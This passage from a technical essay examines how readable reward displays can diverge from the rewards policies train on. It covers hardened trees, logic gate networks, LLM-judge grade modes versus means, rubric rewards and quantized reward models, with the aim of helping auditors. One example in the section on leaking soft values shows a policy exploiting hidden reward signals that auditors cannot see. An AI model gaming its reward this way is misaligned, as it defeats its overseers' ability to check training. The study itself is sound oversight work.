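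The hardened trees were easy to read. A tree of the depth used in these experiments can have up to 255 nodes, but after Marton and colleagues removed the tests that could never change the outcome, the hardened trees had 16.5 on average. The ones for Mountain Car had 3, which is one test with two possible outcomes. An auditor given a tree that short might think the model was simple.

These losses probably overstate the gap for reward models. They include the effect of the reduction to one feature, which Kalra and Brown's reward trees don't undergo, and Marton and colleagues don't report how much of the loss that step causes. Mistakes by a policy also compound. If a hardened CartPole policy made one fatal mistake in every 130 steps and was otherwise perfect, it would average about 128 steps out of 500, so disagreement on less than 1% of steps could remove three quarters of the return. A displayed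 reward model doesn't choose actions, so an error in one state changes only that state's score.

The reduction threatens one conclusion that still held after ordinary hardening. Kalra and Brown could show that their CartPole reward ignored the cart's position because they inspected the full gates. A feature's absence from a reduced tree doesn't show that the reward ignores it. For example, the root gate above depends on the cart's velocity, but its one-feature version omits velocity.

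### Networks of logic gates

Logic gate networks provide a cleaner test, because hardening them involves choosing among options without dropping any inputs from the options themselves. Each node in such a network applies a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to two true-or-false inputs. There are 16 possible operations. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, explain how gradient descent can choose among them. Arithmetic replaces logic, so that AND becomes $ab$ and exclusive OR becomes $a + b - 2ab$, and each node outputs a weighted mixture of all 16 operations:

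$$f(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \pi_i\, g_i(a,b), \qquad \pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Training adjusts the 16 numbers $z_i$ at every node. Afterwards, the argmax step keeps only the operation with the largest weight. For example, a node that is 60% AND and 40% OR outputs 0.4 when its inputs are 1 and 0. After the argmax step, it is an AND gate and outputs 0 for the same inputs. The outputs of the last layer count as votes for the classes, and the network predicts the class with the most votes.

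Petersen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from hardening as minimal. In *LILogic Net*, Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis (2025) found that hardening noticeably changed accuracy on images of handwritten digits early in training, when the mixtures were still spread over many gates. By the end, the difference was below 0.1 percentage points. An auditor who hardens an early checkpoint of a reward model could therefore get a much worse copy than one made by hardening the finished model.

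Those networks had at most four layers. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports losses of about 3 percentage points in networks of up to 12 layers trained on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs. The gap grew with depth. In the standard network, almost half of the gates, most of them in the early layers, had weights spread about as widely as before training, so the argmax step for those gates was close to arbitrary.

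Yousefi and colleagues reduced the gap by 98%. They added random numbers, called Gumbel noise, to the $z_i$ and let each node use only the operation with the highest noisy value whenever the network computed an output. They attributed the improvement to the noise, which they said steered training towards solutions that still work after small changes. Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, tested the noise and the use of a single operation separately on black-and-white digit images. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, at a setting that spreads the weights widely.

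| What each node computes in training | Gumbel noise | Gap at the end | Largest gap during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of all gates | no | 0.6 | 24 |
| Mixture of all gates | yes | 2.1 | 40 |
| One gate | no | 0 | 0 |
| One gate | yes | 0.0 | 1.1 |

In Kim's networks, noise alone made the gap larger, and the single-gate computation closed it. Yousefi and colleagues' comparison partly supports this, since adding the single-gate step to the noise reduced the gap further. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) also computes with the hard choices throughout training, which avoids a gap from hardening them later.

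Kim attributes the gap to the mixture's ability to get a low training loss by blending several gates, none of which would do well alone. Hardening then keeps only one of them. A reward tree that fits preferences with averages over leaves can do the same, so part of its accuracy on training comparisons may come from in-between values that no single leaf contains.

### Why accuracy can mislead about rankings

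A classifier's accuracy depends only on which class wins for each image, so a gap of 0.1 points doesn't show that the copy is nearly perfect. Suppose one image gets 60 votes for "seven" and another gets 58, with every other class below 40. After hardening, the counts for "seven" are 52 and 55. Both images keep their label, so accuracy stays the same, but if the count were a reward, hardening would have reversed the ranking of the two images.

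Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel. A network that is right on 90% of images before and after hardening may now misclassify 5% of the images it had right and correctly classify as many that it had wrong. The quantized reward models that Shewale's group tested are an example. In one case, accuracy hardly changed although some preferences did.

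Accuracy can also overstate the problem. Suppose a model labels a response acceptable if it scores above 0.5, and hardening lowers every score by 0.2. Responses that scored between 0.5 and 0.7 now get the opposite label, which could greatly reduce accuracy. But because every score fell by the same amount, the responses keep their order, best-of-n would pick the same one, and the advantages under GRPO would be the same. To learn how many pairs of responses changed order, an auditor has to compare the scores from before and after hardening directly.

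### When every gate is nearly certain

Gaps shrink as weights concentrate, but Gerlach (2026) proves in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that confidence in each gate is not enough to guarantee a small gap. A developer's assurance that a tree's routing is "nearly hard" may therefore be insufficient for an auditor.

Gerlach separates three reasons why a hardened network may do worse than the best possible one. The training gap is how much worse the trained soft network does than the best soft network. The relaxation gap is the loss of the best soft network minus that of the best discrete network. It is never positive, because every discrete network is also a soft network. The discretization gap is the change in loss from hardening the trained network, and it can be positive or negative.

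Suppose the trained soft network has a loss of 0.30, the best soft network 0.25, the best discrete network 0.28 and the hardened network 0.33. The three gaps are 0.05, −0.03 and 0.03. Their sum, 0.05, is the distance between the hardened network and the best discrete one. An auditor checking a display cares mainly about the discretization gap. A large training gap means the reward is worse than it could be, but the display can still be a faithful copy of that reward. Even if the discretization gap is zero, many individual scores may have changed, because the gap compares only average losses.

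Gerlach also reports that Kim divides the discretization gap into a selection gap and a computation gap. The selection gap comes from replacing the mixture with its top gate. The computation gap comes from then evaluating that gate as true-or-false logic instead of arithmetic. This second gap is zero when the inputs are 0 or 1, as they were in the digit images behind Kim's table. Choosing a single leaf in a reward tree corresponds to the selection gap. Kim's bound on the error at each node has the same form as the earlier bound for reward trees, with the top gate in place of the top leaf.

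The proof of Gerlach's theorem builds a network in which these small errors all have the same sign. For example, the network might predict a quantity that is 1 with probability 0.64 and 0 otherwise, for which the best constant prediction under squared error is 0.64. The network adds up the outputs of 1,000 gates and multiplies the total by 0.064. Every gate gives 99% of its weight to "always 0" and 1% to "always 1", so each outputs 0.01. The total is therefore 10 and the prediction is 0.64, which no soft network could improve on.

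Hardening turns every gate into "always 0", so the prediction drops to 0 and the expected squared error rises by 0.64², or 0.4096. A discrete network with exactly ten gates set to "always 1" would have predicted 0.64 and done as well as the soft one. With 100,000 gates, each could have 99.99% of its weight on "always 0" and the error would rise by the same amount. The training and relaxation gaps are both zero here, so the whole increase is a discretization gap.

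Training need not produce anything like this constructed network. But Gerlach also hardened individual gates in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the effect on the loss. The spread of a gate's weights was generally a poor predictor of that effect, with rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 depending on the layer. The change in the gate's output multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to that output was a better predictor, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.99.

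A single shallow reward tree is safer than Gerlach's network. With four gates that are each 99% certain and leaf values between 0 and 1, the earlier bound keeps the soft and hard scores for a state within 0.04 of each other. The trouble starts when a reward adds up many states. Imagine a tree with one gate and two leaves, worth 0 and 1, and two trajectories of 200 states:

- In trajectory A, every state has a 1% chance of reaching the leaf worth 1. The soft rewards add up to 2, and the hard rewards to 0.
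- In trajectory B, one state has a 99% chance of reaching that leaf and the others have practically none. The soft rewards add up to 0.99, and the hard rewards to 1.

The gate is at least 99% certain in every state, yet the soft reward prefers A and the hard reward prefers B. A reward that sums the outputs of many trees could reverse the ranking of two single responses in the same way. An auditor told that routing is nearly hard should therefore ask how much probability falls outside the top leaf over a whole trajectory. In this example, it adds up to 2.00 for A and 0.01 for B. Together, these exceed the hard reward's margin of 1, so the bound does not guarantee the ranking.

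### Written rules with a smooth minimum

Some rewards start out as readable rules that the developer then relaxes for training. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "for the next ten steps, stay at least one metre from the wall". It assigns each trajectory a robustness score. For this rule, the score is the smallest distance from the wall over the ten steps, minus one metre, and a positive score means the trajectory obeyed the rule.

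A minimum gives gradient descent information only about the worst step. Developers can replace it with a smooth minimum,

$$\text{smin}_k(x_1,\dots,x_m) = -\frac{1}{k}\log \sum_{i=1}^m e^{-k x_i},$$

where $k$ controls the sharpness. The size of the error follows from the sum. Its largest term is $e^{-k \min x}$, so the sum is at least that term and at most $m$ times it. Taking logarithms and dividing by $-k$ gives

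$$\min_i x_i - \frac{\log m}{k} \;\le\; \text{smin}_k(x) \;\le\; \min_i x_i.$$

With ten steps and $k = 10$, the smooth score is never too high and is at most 0.23 too low. This evidence applies directly to rewards, because a policy can train on the smooth score while an auditor reads the rule. Unlike the bound for a soft tree, this one doesn't depend on the input, so an auditor can calculate it before seeing any trajectory.

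Smoothing can still reverse the ranking of two trajectories within that range. Suppose one trajectory keeps 0.5 metres of spare distance at all ten steps, while another has 0.4 metres at one step and 2 metres at the rest. The written rule scores them 0.5 and 0.4, but the smooth scores are 0.27 and 0.40, so a policy trained on the smooth scores would learn to prefer the trajectory that goes nearer to the wall. If the exact scores differ by more than 0.23, the smooth version preserves their order. A positive smooth score guarantees that the trajectory obeyed the rule, but a slightly negative one doesn't prove a violation.

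More complicated rules have looser error bounds. "At every one of the next ten steps, be within ten steps of a charging station visit" takes a minimum over the ten steps and, for each one, a maximum over the steps when the visit could happen. A smooth maximum of the matching form is too high by up to $\log(m)/k$, so the errors can go in both directions. With ten terms in both the minimum and the maximum and $k = 10$, an auditor would need two smooth scores to differ by more than 0.46 to be sure that the exact scores have the same order.

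Rules that cover more steps need a larger $k$. For a minimum over 1,000 steps, $k = 10$ allows an error of 0.69 metres, which is too much for a rule about one metre of distance. Setting $k$ to 100 reduces the error to 0.07 metres but brings back much of the original difficulty. A step five centimetres farther from the wall than the worst step gets 61% as much gradient as the worst one when $k = 10$, but less than 1% when $k = 100$.

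## Whole-number scores read from a continuous judge

Instead of training a separate reward network, developers can ask a general-purpose language model, called a judge, to grade each response, for instance from 1 to 5, and use the grade as the reward. The judge's scores look readable from the start, but the judge assigns a probability to each of the five grades, and a policy can train on a number computed from all five probabilities even when the displayed score is 4.

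### From token probabilities to a score

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a number called a logit to every token it could write next. When a judge is about to write its grade, the developer can take the logits $z_1, \dots, z_5$ of the tokens "1" to "5" and turn them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{mode} = \arg\max_k p_k, \qquad \text{mean} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k.$$

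The mode is the most likely grade, which the judge outputs if it always picks its most likely token. The mean is the average of all the grades, weighted by their probabilities. Some researchers now use the mean by default, as in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026).

Taking the mode to get a whole-number grade is a form of hardening, so it can reverse rankings even though the grade looks like a rounded score. The table shows three responses to one prompt and the advantages GRPO would compute if they formed a group.

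| Response | Judge's probabilities | Mode | Mean | Advantage from modes | Advantage from means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% on 4, 49% on 5 | 4 | 4.49 | −0.71 | 1.39 |
| B | 51% on 4, 49% on 1 | 4 | 2.53 | −0.71 | −0.91 |
| C | 40% on 5, 30% on 2, 30% on 1 | 5 | 2.90 | 1.41 | −0.48 |

A and B both display a 4, although their means are almost two points apart. C displays a higher score than A, a 5, but its mean is much lower than A's. If the policy trains on the means, training will make A more common and C less common, the opposite of what an auditor who reads the modes will expect.

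Rounding the means would have given 4, 3 and 3. That display ties B with C but reverses nothing.

Response C is unusual because the judge's probability is split between the top and bottom of the scale, but reversals can also occur when each distribution has a single peak. Suppose the judge gives one response a 40% probability of a 3, 35% of a 4 and 25% of a 5, and gives another 40% of a 4, 35% of a 3 and 25% of a 2. The first response has the lower displayed grade (3 versus 4) but the higher mean (3.85 versus 3.15).

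An auditor who knows the probability of the displayed grade can sometimes rule out a reversal. Suppose two responses display the neighbouring grades $k$ and $k+1$, each with probability $p$. The higher-graded response has its lowest possible mean, $1 + kp$, when all its remaining probability falls on 1. The other has its highest possible mean, $kp + 5(1-p)$, when all its remaining probability falls on 5. A reversal is impossible if the first mean is larger, which requires $p$ above 80%. On a scale from 1 to $K$, the threshold is $(K-1)/K$, or 89% for nine grades and 99% for a hundred.

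### How often the mode hides a preference

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the accuracy of the mean and the mode on pairs of responses for which people had already identified the better one. They tested four judges from 2024 with three ways of asking for a judgment, each with and without written reasoning before the grade. The test sets were MT-Bench and the four categories of RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 such pairs. The mean was more accurate in 92 of the 120 resulting combinations.

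Ties explain most of the gap between the mean and the mode. When GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B graded each response separately from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, the mode tied on 17% and 35% of RewardBench pairs, respectively. The mean picked the better response on 72% and 69% of those tied pairs. Because a tie counts as half correct, the mean was 22 percentage points more accurate than the mode on GPT-4o's tied pairs. This accounts for 3.7 points of the mean's 4.0-point lead across all pairs.

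A displayed tie from these judges therefore often hides a real preference, which matches human preferences more often than chance. Training a policy on the mean would reward it according to that preference.

Reversals seem to be less common, but the same experiments show that they occur. Wang, Zhang and Choi also compared the two methods on the MT-Bench pairs where the mode picked a winner. For Llama without reasoning, the mode was 1.0 percentage point less accurate than the mean on a 9-point scale and 3.0 percentage points less accurate on a 99-point scale. When both methods pick a winner, their accuracy can differ only if they rank some pairs in opposite orders, so at least 1% of these pairs must be reversals on the 9-point scale and at least 3% on the 99-point scale. The true rates could be higher, because reversals where the mean is right cancel out those where the mode is right.

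A finer scale doesn't fix the problems with using the mode as the score. The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench without written reasoning, with the share of tied pairs in brackets where reported.

| Score used | GPT-4o, 1–9 | GPT-4o, 1–99 | Llama, 1–9 | Llama, 1–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 88.0% | 86.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Rounded mean | 85.2% (16%) | 86.5% (3%) | 75.0% (26%) | 78.5% (7%) |
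| Mode | 84.0% (17%) | 81.7% (20%) | 72.2% (35%) | 72.0% (24%) |

On a 99-point scale, the rounded mean is nearly as accurate as the mean itself, while the mode still ties on a fifth to a quarter of the pairs. The mode ties this often partly because judges give round numbers extra probability. In one setting on this scale, GPT-4o's probability for a typical multiple of five was 18 times that for a number next to it. A developer who wants a whole-number display can therefore keep most of the ranking by rounding the mean on a fine scale.

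But the displayed score has to come from the same judge call as the reward, because querying the judge again on a different scale gives a different function. When Wang, Zhang and Choi changed GPT-4o's scale from 9 grades to 99, the order of the mean scores reversed for 8% of RewardBench pairs and nearly 14% of MT-Bench pairs. Some of that change occurred because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens.

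### Judges that reason first

Written reasoning brings the mode and the mean closer together. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before grading, its grade distributions on RewardBench were less than half as wide, and the mean's accuracy lead over the mode fell from 4.0 points to 2.3. For Llama, the lead fell from 7.1 points to 3.1. Ties also became less frequent, falling to 13% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama, and the mean was right on a smaller share of them (64% and 60%).

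The narrower distribution describes only the grade that follows one particular explanation, so it doesn't show that the judge's grade is stable. A second run may produce a different explanation and a different grade. If half the runs end in a near-certain 4 and half in a near-certain 2, the mode and the mean agree within each run, but the average over many runs is 3.

Developers do average a judge's grades over several runs. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a judge that gives whole-number grades from 1 to 10 in several independent calls, and the mean grade decides which response wins. If a policy trains on such a mean, an auditor who sees the grade from a single call sees only one draw from the distribution of grades.

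### Lost information and newer judges

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) formalize the argument against whole-number grades in *TrustJudge*, proving that two distributions with different amounts of uncertainty can have the same discrete score but different means. They also measured how often a judge's grades conflicted with its own choice between two responses. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, replacing a printed grade from 1 to 5 with a mean taken on a finer scale reduced conflicts from 23.32% to 14.89%.

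That improvement combines two changes, the finer scale and the mean. It also depends on what counted as a conflict. Equal grades counted as a conflict if the judge preferred one response in a direct comparison, so breaking these ties at random would have removed about half of such conflicts. The result supports the claim that whole numbers lose information, but it doesn't show how much of that information the mean alone recovers.

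The mean loses information too. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that splits its probability equally between 1 and 3, which has the same mean as a judge that is certain of 2. This loss is harmless for an auditor if the policy trains on the mean, because the policy never receives the missing information either.

"The mean" can refer to more than one number. *TrustJudge* criticizes an earlier method, G-Eval, for summing each grade times its probability without first normalizing the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose one response has a normalized mean of 4.0 with 88% of the judge's probability on grade tokens, and another has a normalized mean of 3.7 with 99% on grade tokens. The unnormalized sums are 3.52 and 3.66, which reverses the order, so an auditor needs the developer's formula as well as the judge.

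More recent judges still produce many ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the pairs were tied, compared with 16.1% in the reference scores. Choosing the response with the highest grade gave 21.0% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have given.

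Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare responses side by side. On 3,662 pairs that had tied grades but different reference scores, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time, and its choice matched the reference scores on 78.5% of the pairs. The model could therefore often tell the responses apart, but this doesn't show that the token probabilities behind the grades contained the same preference, because a direct comparison is a different task and Landesberg didn't compute the means.

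The coarseness here comes from the judge's printed output. When Landesberg rounded the grades to a 20-step scale, the quality of selection stayed the same. If a developer selects or trains on GPT-5's printed grades, an auditor who sees them rounded to 20 steps therefore loses almost nothing. Their scores differ substantially only if the developer uses probabilities or averages and the auditor doesn't.

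Judges also differ in how much of a scale they use. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that two Qwen3 judges gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems close to 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores over the range. A displayed tie between two solutions is therefore much weaker evidence of equal quality from one of the Qwen3 judges.

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence from direct comparisons of the mode and the mean in newer models. They tested small judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters on five scales, and the mean agreed with human ratings better than the mode in most runs. They left out runs in which a method gave every response the same score, because rank correlation is undefined for them. This exclusion probably favours the mode, which is more likely to produce a constant score.

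### Rules and rubrics

A single grade shows little about why a response earned it. Developers can make the reward easier to interpret by asking the judge a series of yes-or-no questions and combining the answers with fixed weights. An auditor can read the questions and weights, but still has to find out whether the policy's reward was computed from the answers or from the probabilities the judge assigned to them.

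OpenAI used probabilities in an early system of this kind. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a policy on refusals into statements such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". A language model answered yes or no to each, and the probability of "yes" became a feature $\phi_i$ of the response $c$ to the prompt $p$. The policy then trained with PPO on

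$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c),$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights so that the total, including $R_{\text{rm}}$, ranked good responses above bad ones. A list of the rules and weights is therefore an incomplete account of the reward even before anyone rounds the probabilities.

To evaluate the trained policy, Mu and colleagues converted each probability into a yes or no with a threshold tuned on 518 labeled responses, and reported the share of responses that passed. They state openly that this differs from the sum used in training, and it is sensible for an evaluation. But it means the published labels and the training reward are different functions.

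The difference is larger for some features, such as the probability that a response belongs to a class like "ideal". Mu and colleagues computed this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant statements and normalizing across classes, and included it in the reward alongside the individual statements. If an ideal refusal must satisfy four statements, a response with a probability of 0.6 on each and a response with 0.99 on each both pass all four at a threshold of 0.5, but their products before normalization are 0.13 and 0.96.

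Many current systems do train on the yes-or-no answers. They use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for each prompt. In *CoCA* (2026), the reward for response $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j s_j z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,s_j>0} s_j},$$

where $s_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$ and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *MetaRubric* (2026) also use verdicts of 0 or 1. In these systems an auditor who sees the logged verdicts and the points can recompute the score that enters GRPO exactly.

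Responses that tie in such a display also receive equal reward from the policy's training signal. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run with about seven binary criteria per prompt, in which the number of responses with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The reward did not distinguish between perfect responses.

Ties also slow training, which gives developers a reason to return to probabilities. *SERPO* (2026) argues that hard verdicts create ties and shrink the advantages in GRPO. It therefore scores each criterion by dividing the probability of a positive verdict by the combined probability of a positive or negative verdict.

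This choice can reverse rankings. Take a rubric with criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and a reward equal to the weighted average of the probabilities:

- One response has a probability of 0.55 on every criterion. Its displayed score is 10 out of 10, and its reward is 0.55.
- Another has 0.98, 0.98 and 0.45. Its displayed score is 8 out of 10, and its reward is 0.87.

The reward and the displayed fraction can differ more when the judge is less certain about the criteria. If $p_k$ is the judge's probability that criterion $k$ is met and each verdict is the more likely answer, they differ by at most the weighted average of $\min(p_k, 1-p_k)$. In the example, this bound is 0.45 for the first response and about 0.11 for the second. The sum of these bounds exceeds the displayed margin of 0.2, so the response with the higher displayed score may not have the higher reward.

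An auditor can't tell from the word "rubric" which version a developer used. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores, without requiring those scores to be 0 or 1. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model that estimates quality from the whole pattern of verdicts, and updates that model as the policy changes. An auditor who added up the points in that system would compute a different reward from the one the policy trains on.

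Training on logged 0s and 1s can be equivalent to training on probabilities. If a judge samples its verdict instead of always giving the likelier one, a criterion with a 0.55 probability of a yes earns its points in 55% of calls. Over many similar responses, the average reward is the same as if the developer had used 0.55 directly. An auditor who reruns the judge and takes only the likelier answer would record a yes every time.

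### Information that leaks through soft values

Research on concept bottleneck models gives a reason to think that the decimals a yes-or-no display removes are more than noise. The first part of such a classifier predicts concepts that people can name, such as whether a bird has red wings, and the second part predicts the species from those concepts alone. Developers can pass the concepts to the second part as either yes-or-no labels or probabilities.

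When the second part receives probabilities, it can use information that the concept's name doesn't cover, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the first part gives "red wings" a probability of about 0.7 for one red-winged species and 0.9 for another, perhaps because their usual backgrounds differ. The second part can then separate the species with a threshold of 0.8. Someone who read only the hard labels would see "yes" for both and conclude that the model couldn't distinguish them.

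Liu and colleagues ran an experiment with the same structure, using judges in place of concepts. They trained a small model to predict human ratings from the modes of six judges' outputs, the means, or both. Its predictions had an average rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.26 with only the modes, 0.31 with only the means, and 0.37 with both. The decimals therefore carried information that a learning system could use. The modes still helped when the means were available, which suggests that the shape of the distribution matters too.

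In that experiment the extra information was about quality, because the model was trained to predict human ratings. A policy can exploit anything that raises its reward, whether or not it reflects quality. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang, Zhang and Choi trained a policy, so they did not test how much policies use these decimals.

Suppose a rule-based reward gives judgmental refusals a weight of −2, and the judge's probability that a refusal is judgmental rises from 0.05 to 0.30 as refusals get longer, whatever their tone. With a threshold of 0.5, every refusal gets the label "not judgmental", but the longest earn half a point less reward than the shortest. The policy would learn to refuse briefly, and an auditor who read the rules and the labels would find nothing about length in either.

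## Copies of a reward model at lower numerical precision

Hardened trees and whole-number grades are simpler for an auditor to examine than the original reward. Quantization only reduces the computing resources needed to run the reward model, which gives people a reason to use the copy in place of the original. An auditor may test a 4-bit copy of the reward model that trained the policy, or a developer may train the policy with a 4-bit copy of the reward model that an auditor approved. In both cases, test results for one version may not hold for the other.

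### Storing a weight in four bits

Most large models keep each parameter, or weight, as a 16-bit number, often in a format called BF16. Four bits allow only 16 different codes, so a quantizer has to decide which values the codes stand for. The simplest scheme, round-to-nearest, cuts each weight matrix into blocks and gives each block its own scale factor $s$. *LQ-LoRA* (2023) states the rule for $b$ bits:

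$$s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{w}_i = s \cdot \text{clamp}\!\left(\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right);\; -2^{b-1},\; 2^{b-1}-1\right).$$

With four bits, the scale factor $s$ is the largest weight in the block divided by 7, and the clamp keeps the rounded numbers between −8 and 7. The computer stores these whole numbers and one scale factor per block.

If a block holds the four weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04, the scale factor is 0.1, the stored numbers are 7, −3, 1 and 0, and the copy's weights are 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. If the first weight is 2.10 instead, the scale factor rises to 0.3 and the copy's weights become 2.10, −0.30, 0 and 0. The largest weight is still exact, but 0.11 now rounds to 0 as well. Real blocks hold 64 or 128 weights, and in smaller blocks one large weight affects fewer others. *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise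 Optimal Float (BOF4)* (2025) credits part of its method's success to preserving large weights.

Other quantizers place the 16 levels unevenly. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so the NF4 format, introduced in *QLoRA* (2023), puts more levels near zero. According to *Towards Green AI* (2026), the software library bitsandbytes applies NF4 by dividing each block of 64 weights by its largest absolute value, then assigning each result to the nearest level. When the model runs, the software converts the codes back to 16-bit numbers before multiplying, so the error comes from the stored weights, not the arithmetic.

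GPTQ also uses sample text. It chooses the rounded weights so that each layer's output on that text changes as little as possible, even if some individual weights end up further from their original values.

### An audit run on a copy

Eight billion weights take 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and about 4 gigabytes plus the scale factors at 4 bits. This difference can determine who is able to run a model. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) audited a 4-bit version of the judge Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because it fits into 16 gigabytes of memory on an ordinary Apple computer.

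KC asked the judge to compare good responses with deliberately damaged ones in four languages, then combined its accuracy, consistency and biases into a reliability score. The score was 0.714 in Hindi. In Swahili it was 0.550, below KC's threshold of 0.65, so KC concluded that Qwen2.5-7B should not judge Swahili without further safeguards. But KC tested only the 4-bit copy, not the 16-bit judge, so the results can't show how much of the Swahili problem comes from quantization. KC also acknowledges that the scores are rough, because each language had only ten reference responses. When Shewale and colleagues quantized the same judge in two other ways, 4.8% and 6.4% of its preferences on RewardBench changed.

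### Flips in eight reward models

The best evidence on quantized rewards comes from the main experiment by Shewale and colleagues. They scored all 2,985 RewardBench pairs with six Skywork and two GRM reward models, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, running each model in BF16 and in up to four 4-bit versions. They counted a flip whenever a 4-bit version reversed the BF16 ranking of a pair, whichever ranking was correct. The table gives the share of pairs that flipped in the Skywork models, with the change in accuracy in percentage points in brackets. FP4 is the default format for 4-bit loading in bitsandbytes.

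| Reward model | NF4 | FP4 | Round-to-nearest | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 6.8% (−2.08) | 12.3% (−5.49) | 12.3% (−4.96) | 7.7% (−2.78) |
| Llama, 1B | 4.0% (−0.03) | 7.0% (−2.14) | 7.0% (−1.54) | 9.2% (−4.22) |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 3.6% (−0.97) | 5.4% (−2.61) | 6.2% (−3.32) | 4.5% (−1.47) |
| Llama, 3B | 2.4% (−0.90) | 3.6% (−1.54) | 3.0% (−0.34) | 2.9% (−1.31) |
| Qwen3, 4B | 1.2% (−0.44) | 1.9% (−0.57) | 2.3% (−0.60) | 1.8% (−0.57) |
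| Qwen3, 8B | 1.2% (−0.20) | 1.4% (−0.13) | 1.6% (−0.74) | 1.1% (−0.10) |

The GRM models fall in the same range, with flip rates from 2.7% to 5.0%. Flip rates are also higher on hard material, reaching 12–13% on RewardBench's adversarial instruction-following pairs, compared with low single digits on easy chat.

Accuracy reflects only the net change in correctly ranked pairs, so it can hide changes in individual rankings. Under NF4, the accuracy of the Llama model with 1 billion parameters fell from 88.41% to 88.38%, a difference of one pair, but 119 pairs flipped, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

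Shewale and colleagues call the accuracy check "close to blind", which is a little strong. Accuracy fell by more than a point in half of the table's 24 cells, and the flip rate in each of those cells was at least 2.9%. A large drop in accuracy proves that many pairs flipped, since the flip rate can never be smaller than the change in accuracy. But a developer who reports that accuracy "barely moved" has given an auditor almost no information about how many rankings changed.

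The two accuracy figures give little information about the flip rate. Either the original or the copy must be wrong on every flipped pair, so the flip rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. For the Llama model, that sum is 11.59% plus 11.62%, or 23.2% of all pairs, and the accuracy figures are consistent with any flip rate from 0.03% to 23.2%.

A quantizer that reproduces layer outputs more accurately doesn't necessarily flip fewer pairs. On the Llama 1B model, GPTQ had about a third of the output error of round-to-nearest in the layers Shewale's team checked, yet it flipped 9.2% of pairs, against 7.0% for round-to-nearest. GPTQ minimizes layer-output error, and its objective doesn't include the order of two scores.

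### Why gains and losses cancel

The cancellation looks like a coincidence, because a model that is right 88% of the time has far more correct rankings that could become wrong than wrong ones that could become correct. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024, *Accuracy is Not All You Need*) had found the same pattern in language models that answer multiple-choice questions. They called a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right a "flip". Across six ways of quantizing, accuracy moved by at most 2 percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only a version with 8-bit weights and 16-bit intermediate results was nearly free of flips.

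The proposed explanation is that models are less sure of their wrong answers. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the probability of Llama2-70B's top answer exceeded that of the runner-up by 0.76 when the top answer was right, but by only 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to overturn a small lead. Consistent with this, one 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

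The same reasoning applies to the reward model with 60 losses and 59 gains. Before quantization, its accuracy was 88.41%, or about 2,639 pairs ranked correctly and 346 wrongly. Quantization flipped 2.3% of the correct rankings and 17% of the wrong ones. Losses and gains also cancel more easily with pairs than with exam questions, because a wrong ranking of two responses can only flip to the right one, while a wrong answer to a four-option question may change to another wrong one.

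*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two versions of a model both have accuracy $\alpha$, the share of questions that both answer correctly can be anything from $\max(0, 2\alpha - 1)$ to $\alpha$. At 60% accuracy, the range is 20% to 60%.

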